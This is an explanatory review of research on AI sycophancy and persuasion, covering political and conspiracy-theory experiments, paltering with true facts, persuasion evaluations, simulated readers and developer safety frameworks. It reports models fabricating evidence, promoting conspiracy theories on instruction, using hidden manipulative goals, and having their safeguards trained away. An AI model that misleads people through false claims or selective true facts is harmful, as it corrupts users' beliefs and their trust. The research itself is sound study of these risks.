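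The preference for agreement is clearer for personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, saying it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Many users can apparently tell the AIs apart and still prefer the one that makes them feel understood.

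### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares sycophancy with. Suppose people are 60% sure of a view without any AI, 62% after talking to a sycophantic model and 50% after talking to one that challenges them. Comparing the two models gives a gap of 12 points, but sycophancy accounts for only two of them. As Conlon and Schwardmann note, Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with an anti-sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,099 people and used a neutral AI as the comparison. They found that a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less. The outcomes were not identical, but the contrast suggests that some of the harm in such studies is the absence of the benefit people get from being challenged.

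Comparing two ways of training a model helps a developer choose between them. To help people decide whether to consult a chatbot at all, a study needs a group with no AI, which shows what would happen without one.

The studies also differ in how much information the chatbot supplied. In the number puzzle, an example chosen to fit a person's guess taught them almost nothing new. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, even a slanted answer contained facts and some opposing arguments, so people could learn from it. Sycophancy is probably most dangerous when the user supplies all the facts or the chatbot selects evidence to fit a guess. It is probably least dangerous when the chatbot, even while agreeing, tells the user things they don't know.

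Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident that they had made the right decision, even though the chatbot had moved them away from the option they first leaned towards. Researchers who measured only confidence might have wrongly concluded that AI advice entrenched participants' existing views in those tasks.

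## Persuasion by many factual-looking claims

Besides agreeing with people, models can persuade them to change their views. The best evidence suggests that models do this mainly by making many factual claims, some of them false.

### More claims, more persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues, drawn from a set of 707, with one of 19 language models. Participants rated a statement about an issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view. They then talked for about nine minutes on average to a model that the researchers had told to argue for the statement, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is this group's average final rating minus that of a control group that had no such conversation. *Science* published the study in December 2025, and the University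 of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) confirms the study size given in the earlier preprint, with nearly 77,000 participants and 91,000 conversations.

The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible, while others were to present facts and evidence, tell stories, or appeal to the participant's moral values. GPT-4o then identified 466,769 checkable claims across all the conversations, and a version of it with web search scored their accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers judged a sample of 198 messages, and their judgments correlated closely with GPT-4o's (0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy). All 198 messages came from a single model, so the check is weaker evidence that the scoring was reliable for the other 18.

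The instruction to present facts moved opinions the most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Persuasion also rose with information density, which is the number of checkable claims in a conversation, regardless of its length. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.99, because there were so few instructions to compare.

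To test whether tailored arguments persuade more, the researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. Tailoring added only 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Two versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers believe differed only in post-training, were 3.50 points apart in persuasiveness.

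The link between claims and persuasion may not be causal. Instructing a model to present facts also changes its tone, message length and choice of arguments, so 0.30 points is not the effect of adding one claim to an otherwise identical conversation. *Just the Facts* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the claims. In this experiment, a model tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories under different constraints.

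| Version | Words from the model | Claims | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,226 | 26.2 | 2.1 |
| Concise | 588 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| Without facts | 829 | 7.1 | 0.9 |

The version without facts was longer than the concise one but contained fewer than half as many claims, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of length. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) conclude from experiments of this kind in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* that facts and evidence matter most.

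Their own study complicates this a little. A few days after someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, they had people with conspiratorial views of the event discuss it with a model. The conversation lowered people's belief in their theories by about 7 points more than a chat on another subject did. The model relied less on evidence than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution and asking questions. Reading a list of the known facts lowered belief by little more than 1 point. The results were similar after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. So a model can persuade with few facts, and facts seem to work better when the model uses them to answer what a person has just said.

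Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied the same question by comparing models with competitive debaters. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare, but the models still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, whereas a model produced 294 words almost at once.

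When the researchers limited a model to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters, who by then had practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which again suggests that claims mattered more than length. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before. At 0.30 points per claim, they should have gained about half a point, which was too small for the experiment to detect. Their actual gain of 1.0 point was not significant.

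### Accuracy often fell where persuasion rose

In the large British study, 81% of claims were accurate, which Hackenburg and colleagues defined as scoring above 50 out of 100. But the share was lower in many of the conditions that persuaded people most. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to present facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell when it was told to present facts, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

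This may be partly because a model asked for many facts soon runs out of ones it has learned well. The instruction to present facts also led the newer GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

Changes in training had a similar effect, with one exception:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
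| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted persuasion | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful earlier conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |

For the second row, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. The reward model did not score accuracy separately. The last two rows come from open models that the researchers could train themselves.

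LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) overstates the study's result in saying that "the most persuasive arguments made by AI tend to be the least accurate". The study compared models and instructions, not individual arguments. The pattern also has exceptions, since when the researchers gave models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

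### What the false claims contributed

Hackenburg and colleagues looked at the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, which moved opinions by 15.9 points. These contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average for all conversations was 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations therefore had more false claims (about 6.6, compared with 0.9) and more true ones (about 15.5, compared with 4.7). Either difference could explain the extra persuasion, so these figures don't show that the false claims caused it.

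To separate them, the researchers fitted an equation to the average results for each condition $i$:

$$\text{persuasion}_i = \alpha + \beta\, n_i + \gamma\, f_i + \text{error}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of claims and $f_i$ is the number of inaccurate ones. An accurate claim adds $\beta$ to persuasion and an inaccurate one adds $\beta + \gamma$, so $\gamma$ is how much more an inaccurate claim persuades than an accurate one. $\gamma$ was not significantly above zero in any of the three experiments.

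If $\gamma$ is zero, each false claim persuaded people as much as a true one. In the contest with debaters, too, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People seem to have responded to how much evidence they saw, without being able to tell how much of it was sound.

The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. This did not make it more persuasive and may have made it slightly less so (−0.73 points, p = .157). The p-value implies that a gain of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra inaccurate claim in every 40, so the experiment provides little evidence about how persuasive a model would be if most of its claims were invented.

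### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that misleads with one that informs. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. Each then talked to a model that argued for or against the theory. An automated check with web search rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

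The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version with nearly all its safeguards removed, the second the standard version, and the third the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The researchers explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence in the first two experiments.

| GPT-4o version | Rise in belief, arguing for | Fall in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
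|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the truthfulness instruction, the model was about as good at raising belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it. OpenAI's usual safeguards made little difference, since the standard version argued for the theory 97% of the time when told to.

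In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, a difference the averages don't show. Truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But average belief at the start was 55, so participants also had somewhat more room to move down than up.

People rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, they gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 when it argued against the theory. They also found it more informative and less adversarial, and the second experiment gave similar results. One sentence in the paper about the pooled results of all four experiments reports higher ratings when the model argued against the theory, but the abstract and discussion contradict it.

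The sentence probably swaps the two conditions. It gives differences of 0.23 standard deviations for the overall rating and 0.09 for trust in AI. In the first two experiments, the model that argued for the theory scored higher by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average across the four ratings, and by 0.09 on trust. The sentence could be right only if the other two experiments reversed the pattern by more than half a standard deviation. Participants also had a reason to prefer the misleading model, since they already half believed the theory and it agreed with them, while the other model challenged them.

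### How true claims can mislead

Even when told to be truthful, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, largely by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, governments have carried out secret experiments on their own citizens, aircraft leave long white trails, and scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Someone who hears only these facts may suspect that the trails are a secret spraying programme, although none of the facts shows that.

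The trick lies in the selection. Suppose there are 20 relevant facts about a theory, and that each doubles the odds that the theory is true if it supports it and halves them if it opposes it. With $s$ supporting and $o$ opposing facts, and assuming that the facts are independent,

$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds before} \times 2^{\,s-o}$$

Suppose 5 facts support a theory and 15 oppose it, and each independently changes the odds by a factor of two. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all 20 should end up about 0.1% sure of the theory. Someone who hears only the 5 supporting facts, and takes them for a fair sample, will be 97% sure. Fact-checking wouldn't catch the problem, because all five facts are true. A listener who knew that the speaker had picked only supporting facts would learn only that five such facts exist, which is true of many false theories.

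In the first three experiments, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, so some of this effect may come from people who named theories supported by more true facts. Still, misleading people evidently did not require many false claims. Checking each claim can catch fabrication but not paltering (misleading people with true statements), which is a problem for scoring persuasion tests.

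### Truthfulness instructions, corrections and disclosure

The instruction to be truthful reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly 60% and left its ability to debunk them almost intact. Some of the reduction came from the model changing sides. It did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to be a 4.6-point increase, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest.

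About 4 points of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points therefore came from weaker arguments, and about 3 came from the model failing to argue as instructed. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to follow instructions, but by this estimate weaker arguments mattered at least as much. The comparison is also less reliable because the truthful version was tested in a separate experiment, with separately recruited participants who were about 11 years younger on average than those in the other experiment.

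A fourth experiment used four leading models of early 2026 with their default safeguards, and again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when told to argue for it | Change in belief when told to argue for it | Fall in belief when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | 18.5 |
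| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 | – |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when told to support it, so belief fell. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three companies had not. Among the three models that followed the instruction, Claude made by far the fewest false claims and raised belief at least as much as the others. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result does not support the idea that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive.

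A later correction can also reverse the increase in belief. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory were told that the model might have used false claims. They then talked to a second model that rebutted those claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment. In the second experiment, it fell by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below its starting level.

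These corrections came under ideal conditions, within minutes and from a model with access to the whole conversation. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would rarely get such a correction. The effect of the corrections may also fade, as the effect of warnings about false headlines did.

Another possible remedy is to tell people in advance that the chatbot is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. The model in that study made 2.01 checkable claims per message, nearly three times the 0.70 in the British study, although the researchers gave it the same instruction on a selection of the same issues. The most likely explanation is that the model was newer, but the study was not a controlled comparison. If so, models now make even more claims than in 2025, when people already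 could not check them all.

### What people believe and what they share

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. The effects on sharing were much more lopsided than the effects on belief. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2.

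The share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points after Claude argued for it and by 8.5 points after Grok did, though neither rise was quite statistically significant. The share did not clearly change after Gemini argued for the theory. It fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory.

Arguing against the theory had more effect on what participants would share, even among those whose belief did not move in the model's direction, so the difference isn't simply because some people were harder to convince. The researchers suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can harm their reputation. A person might come to think that a theory is partly true without wanting to be seen promoting it.

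Nobody published anything, and people may not know what they would share. The result is still encouraging about how far such beliefs would spread, but less so about beliefs that people act on privately, for example by refusing a vaccine.

### Persuasion when a wrong answer costs money

Participants who discuss politics or conspiracy theories lose nothing by being wrong, but Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers. Each quiz question had two options and involved trivia, an illusion or a forecast. Most participants had a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them. The researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Participants knew the advice might not be helpful.

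| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human |
|---|---|---|
| Followed advice towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed advice towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Gap | 42.9 points | 49.8 points |

People followed good advice much more often than bad, so they were far from helpless. Many would have chosen the right answer without advice, though, so these figures don't measure the effect of persuasion alone. Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 3 points when it was honest and 10 when it was deceptive, so its partners were less discerning about which advice to take than the human persuaders' partners were.

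When half the advice was deceptive, people who talked to Claude answered about 71.5% of questions correctly, compared with 74.9% for those who talked to a person. If accuracy under honest advice and under deceptive advice each stayed the same in other mixtures, people would do better with Claude only if at least three quarters of the advice was honest. Greater persuasiveness would then help on balance in an ordinary chatbot that is usually right, though it would also make the chatbot's errors harder to resist.

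Claude became less persuasive over the course of the quiz, while human persuaders did not. The researchers think this is because participants found out it was unreliable. They also link Claude's advantage to language that expressed more conviction, which fits the evidence that a confident tone raises belief. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3 showed that the results depend on the model, and both models are now old.

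### From experiments to elections

In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether models could influence voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved around 10 points. Scientific American's headline, *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, fits the Canadian and Polish results better than those from the United States, where most voters already had firm opinions of both candidates.

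These models also persuaded mostly with facts and evidence. When the researchers told the model in Poland not to use them, it became much less persuasive. In all three countries, models that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than models that argued for the other, even though the instructions were otherwise the same.

It is unclear whether such effects would change an election. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that the large British study covered only one country, that participants were paid, and that, unlike people in a real campaign, they were briefed and gave consent first. Ratings taken minutes after a conversation also overstate its lasting effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, which is still a lot for a nine-minute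 conversation.

The greatest uncertainty is how many people would have these conversations. The British participants had agreed to discuss politics and were paid, though they could have stopped after two turns and continued for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues note that long, fact-filled conversations are the most persuasive, but may also be the hardest to get people to have outside a survey. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points, 40% of that shift lasts until election day, and 2% of voters have such a conversation, average opinion shifts by 0.08 points. A campaign could do much better if it reached mainly undecided voters, or if a chatbot that people already use for other things slanted its answers to political questions.

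The effects extend beyond ratings to donations. In the last experiment of the study with debaters, models competed with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm to raise money for Save the Children. The models were more than three times as effective at getting people to donate real money. These people, too, were already taking part in a study, so the experiment shows how well a model can raise money once someone is talking to it, but not how often a campaign could start such a conversation.

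## What tests of AI persuasion measure and miss

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how far people move towards a position the researchers assigned to the model. Developers now use similar tests, called persuasion evaluations, to help decide whether a model is safe to release. These test either whether a model tries to change people's beliefs or how far it succeeds.

| What a test records | What it can show | What it leaves open |
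|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Whether a model will argue for a claim | Whether it would convince anyone |
| Changes in attitude or belief | How far people moved | Whether they moved towards the truth |
| Actions | Whether people act on what they heard | Whether acting was a good idea |
| Approval | Whether people like or trust the model | Whether it deserves their trust |
| Accuracy | Whether people ended up closer to the truth | Anything about questions with no known answer |

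### From attempts to accuracy

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which tests whether models try to persuade. A model has to argue for a statement to a simulated user whose belief in it starts at 20 out of 100 or lower, and another model judges whether each message tries to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless facts to incitement to mass murder. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of the 100 most harmful cases, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts.

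APE can reveal gaps like this in a model's safeguards without exposing anyone to the arguments. But it counts every attempt equally, whether the argument is weak or strong and whether the claim is true or false. The results are relevant to accuracy only when researchers report them separately for each category of statement.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured actions as well as beliefs. In nine studies at Google, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a question about public policy, finance or health. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read information cards. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to commit to their choice, first in principle and then with money. The model was able to change both beliefs and behaviour. Because the cards were also one-sided,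 the comparison shows what conversation adds to slanted reading, which may be less than the full effect of persuasion.

The researchers also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics. The count did not consistently predict whether the model succeeded, so counting these tactics cannot replace measuring their effects.

Approval is an even worse substitute for accuracy, because people can prefer a model that misleads them, as they did when GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories.

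To score accuracy directly, researchers need questions with known answers, like those in the quiz where Claude or a paid human argued for an assigned option. Following people over several questions also helps. In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 argued for assigned answers, true or false, and people who received feedback learned to adjust how much they relied on the model's advice. A test with a single conversation and no feedback would miss this learning, but chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right.

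### Why movement alone is a poor score

Suppose people give a false claim a 50% probability. One model lowers their belief to 38% and another raises it to 62%. A common measure of accuracy is the squared error, $(b-t)^2$, where $b$ is the person's belief and $t$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

| | Belief afterwards | Movement | Squared error before | Squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
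| First model | 38% | 12 points | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Second model | 62% | 12 points | 0.25 | 0.38 |

If a score records only how far people's beliefs move, the two models score the same, although one informs people and the other misleads them. Squared error penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so the misleading model does slightly more harm (0.134) than the informative one does good (0.106).

The example is close to a real result. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o raised belief in mostly false conspiracy theories slightly more than it lowered it. Ranking the versions by how much they changed belief would therefore put the misleading one first.

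Scoring movement towards the truth as positive and movement away from it as negative would fix this example, but only if the test includes true claims. A model that lowered belief in every claim by 12 points would do well on a test containing only false claims. If half the claims were true, people's beliefs would become slightly less accurate, with their average squared error rising from 0.25 to 0.264. The model would have changed people's response bias without improving their discernment.

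Averages can also hide differences between people. If belief falls from 50% to 26% in half the participants and stays at 50% in the rest, average belief is again 38%, but the average squared error is 0.159 rather than 0.144. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), 84 people reported their beliefs after every message from a model. Of these, 44 barely changed their beliefs and 40 changed them a lot. Researchers should therefore calculate each person's error before averaging.

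The result also depends on who takes part. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. A test on frequent users could make the same model look less persuasive.

### Opinions, selective facts and fading effects

Squared error can't be calculated without a value for $t$, and many political questions have none. For example, nobody can show that a four-day working week is the correct policy. Researchers can still ask what people believe about the relevant facts, such as how output changed in trials of a shorter week. If someone changes their mind about the policy while those beliefs become less accurate, that is a bad sign.

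Another approach is to judge how the model argues. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people sound reasons and evidence and is open about its aims, from manipulation, which bypasses or undermines their ability to reason. This distinction applies to opinions as well as facts. But manipulation is difficult to recognise in a transcript when a model misleads people by selecting true facts.

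Costello and colleagues describe this problem as a gap between local truth (whether each claim is true) and global truth (whether the conclusion is true). To measure global truth, a test has to compare people's final beliefs with what all the evidence supports, which is often a probability. If the evidence gives a claim a 30% probability, someone who falls from 50% to 38% has become more accurate, while someone who falls from 50% to 10% has moved further in the right direction but is still 20 points off. Experts may disagree about the 30%, so forecasting questions are useful because events eventually settle them.

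Persuasive effects also fade. The large British study found that roughly 40% of the change from conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. If 40% of a 12-point change remains, the misled person in the first example will be at 54.8% and the informed one at 45.2%. Their squared errors, which were 0.38 and 0.14 just after the conversation, will be 0.30 and 0.20. Some of the fading can happen within minutes. In the study by Moore and colleagues, the people who moved a lot did so early in the conversation and then drifted partly back. A single rating therefore depends on when researchers ask for it, and a useful test would include another rating weeks later.

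### Simulated readers

Tests on people are slow and expensive, and for the most harmful topics they would be unethical. Many tests therefore use a language model as the reader, but the results are informative only if persuasion changes the model's answers the way it changes people's opinions.

Moore and colleagues found that ordinary simulated readers do not behave like real people. They built one that stores explicit probabilities for a set of related beliefs and updates them after each message. A model judge rated how human each reader's behaviour seemed, from 0 to 100. The new reader scored 81, real people 80 and an ordinary simulated reader 65. The choice of reader also changed which of the leading models looked most persuasive.

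These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the judge, GPT-5.4, may have scored the new reader higher for using a related model, GPT-5.4-mini. Predicting how particular people's beliefs will change is a stricter test than seeming human.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* tested whether simulated readers respond to repetition. Four small models each played a social media user who saw five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed. Each model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, or for another quality such as importance.

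| Simulated reader | Effect of repetition on truth ratings | Effect of repetition on importance ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Only Gemma showed a clear illusory truth effect. Repetition raised Qwen's ratings of importance even more than its ratings of truth, which suggests that Qwen rated familiar statements higher in general. A researcher studying a disinformation campaign would conclude that repetition works well if they used Qwen or Gemma, but that it does nothing if they used GPT-5-nano.

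Gemma's increase is about 16% of the scale, close to the 15% that Hassan and Barber found in people who had seen a statement five times. But a model can match a population's average and still be a poor substitute for it. When the researchers repeated a simulation, they got almost the same ratings, even at a setting meant to make answers more varied, so a thousand runs of one model would not reproduce the variation among a thousand people. Larger models may behave differently.

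Simulations can also mislead the people who evaluate them. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) list the "fluency fallacy" among evaluators' weaknesses and warn that believable dialogue does not show that a model makes decisions as people do. They cite a test in which judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human participant 73% of the time. Researchers could measure the fallacy by having people rate how realistic several simulated readers seem, then checking whether the highest-rated ones predict real changes in belief better than the others.

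### Model judges

A judge that is reliable for one task can be useless for another. In APE, the judge agreed with the majority of three researchers on 84% of messages when it only had to decide whether a message was an attempt to persuade. Kowal and colleagues also told models to persuade at a particular strength from 1 to 100 and had the judge guess the number. It was right about 2% of the time, barely better than chance, and chose some numbers, such as 85, far too often. The models that wrote the messages may be partly responsible, since probably no writer could make strength 63 recognisably different from 64.

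Judges can also respond to features that have little to do with quality. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating items from them in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In 2024 Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that fake references and richer formatting could also sway model judges. All these models are old, and the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that the preference for padding is avoidable.

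Newer models still have trouble telling a persuasive trick from something that resembles one. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) compared six leading models with trained annotators, who marked passages in 50 news articles that might exploit a reader's biases, such as a credential offered in place of evidence. The models marked this use of authority in 30 articles on average, compared with 19 in the final human annotations. They also marked negativity in too many articles, 39 compared with 23. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model scored 0.22 for locating the right passages, while the two human annotators scored 0.50 against each other.

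The models often marked passages that had the surface cue of a manipulative tactic but not the tactic itself, such as an article that quotes an expert and also gives the evidence. If a model is used to count manipulative tactics, honest citations could therefore raise the count. These errors don't show that appeals to authority sway the models, and a model that flags too many such appeals might even be too strict a judge.

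### When a model fact-checker is good enough

A fact-checker's mistakes do not always matter. Suppose that 20% of a model's claims are false, and that the checker flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. It will flag 24% of all claims, and a third of those will be true. Researchers who know both error rates can still recover the right figure:

$$\text{share false} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.24-0.10}{0.80-0.10} = 0.20$$

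The greater danger is that the checker's error rates may differ between the conditions being compared. A model told to give many facts may cite more obscure ones, which are harder to confirm. If the checker then flags 20% of the true claims instead of 10%, it will flag 32% of all claims. The model will seem less accurate even though only the checker's accuracy has changed. Human fact-checkers should therefore test the automated checker separately for each model and instruction.

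How accurate the checker needs to be depends on what it is used for. Moderate error rates are tolerable when comparing averages, if the rates are known and similar across conditions. They are much less tolerable when users rely on the checker to judge a single claim, because a third of its warnings in this example would be wrong.

Researchers also have to decide what score makes a claim accurate or false, and which claims to count. Costello and colleagues counted a claim as false if it scored below 40 out of 100, while in the British study a claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50. The two studies' percentages are therefore not directly comparable. The conspiracy conversations contained about 35 claims each, but only 12 or 13 were concrete, checkable and relevant to the person's belief.

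### How far automated tests agree

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. In one test, a model plays a con artist who tries to get money out of another model. In others, the model rewrites a text to be more persuasive or argues for a false answer. Seven models came first in at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two and last in another.

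The researchers compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average was 0.25. To see whether noise explained this, they divided each correlation $\rho$ by the most that the two tests' reliabilities, $r_a$ and $r_b$, would allow:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{r_a r_b}}$$

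The average correlation rose only to 0.29, so the tests seem to measure different things. Among the five most capable models, which matter most for safety, it was zero.

The scores combine a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to try. In the test with false answers, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood in 64% of its paragraphs instead of supporting it. When it did support the falsehood, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its overall success rate would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%, while a median persuader that always obeyed would score 63%. A regulator who saw only these totals might conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was the weaker persuader. The 91% may overstate its ability, though, if it supported only the falsehoods that were easiest to believe.

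Willingness can also change quickly. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, and its refusal rates on the most harmful topics, which had ranged from 9% to 39%, fell to 2% or less. A low score due to refusals is therefore less reassuring than one due to a lack of ability. Developers can test ability and willingness separately by examining a model before its final safety training.

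The tests that required honest argument agreed fairly well with each other (0.56), while those that required manipulation did not (0.03). With so few tests, this difference could be due to chance. The simulated readers were all the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the study provides little evidence about which test best predicts effects on people.

### What developers and the EU require

OpenAI treated persuasion as one of the main risks in its first safety framework. Its tests for the o1 model in 2024 included the con-artist game and one in which a model had to trick another into saying a secret word. Neither measured whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

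Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 made no commitments on persuasion, because the company thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. Earlier that year, it had published an experiment measuring how much written arguments changed people's agreement with a range of opinions. The model wrote its most persuasive arguments when its instructions allowed it to make things up, so a score based only on the change in agreement would have rewarded fabrication.

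In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm as a result. Google calls this level exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

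This definition mentions harm but not accuracy. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the framework focuses on harmful outcomes because it is concerned with what models can do. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It did not reach the level that would trigger a closer review.

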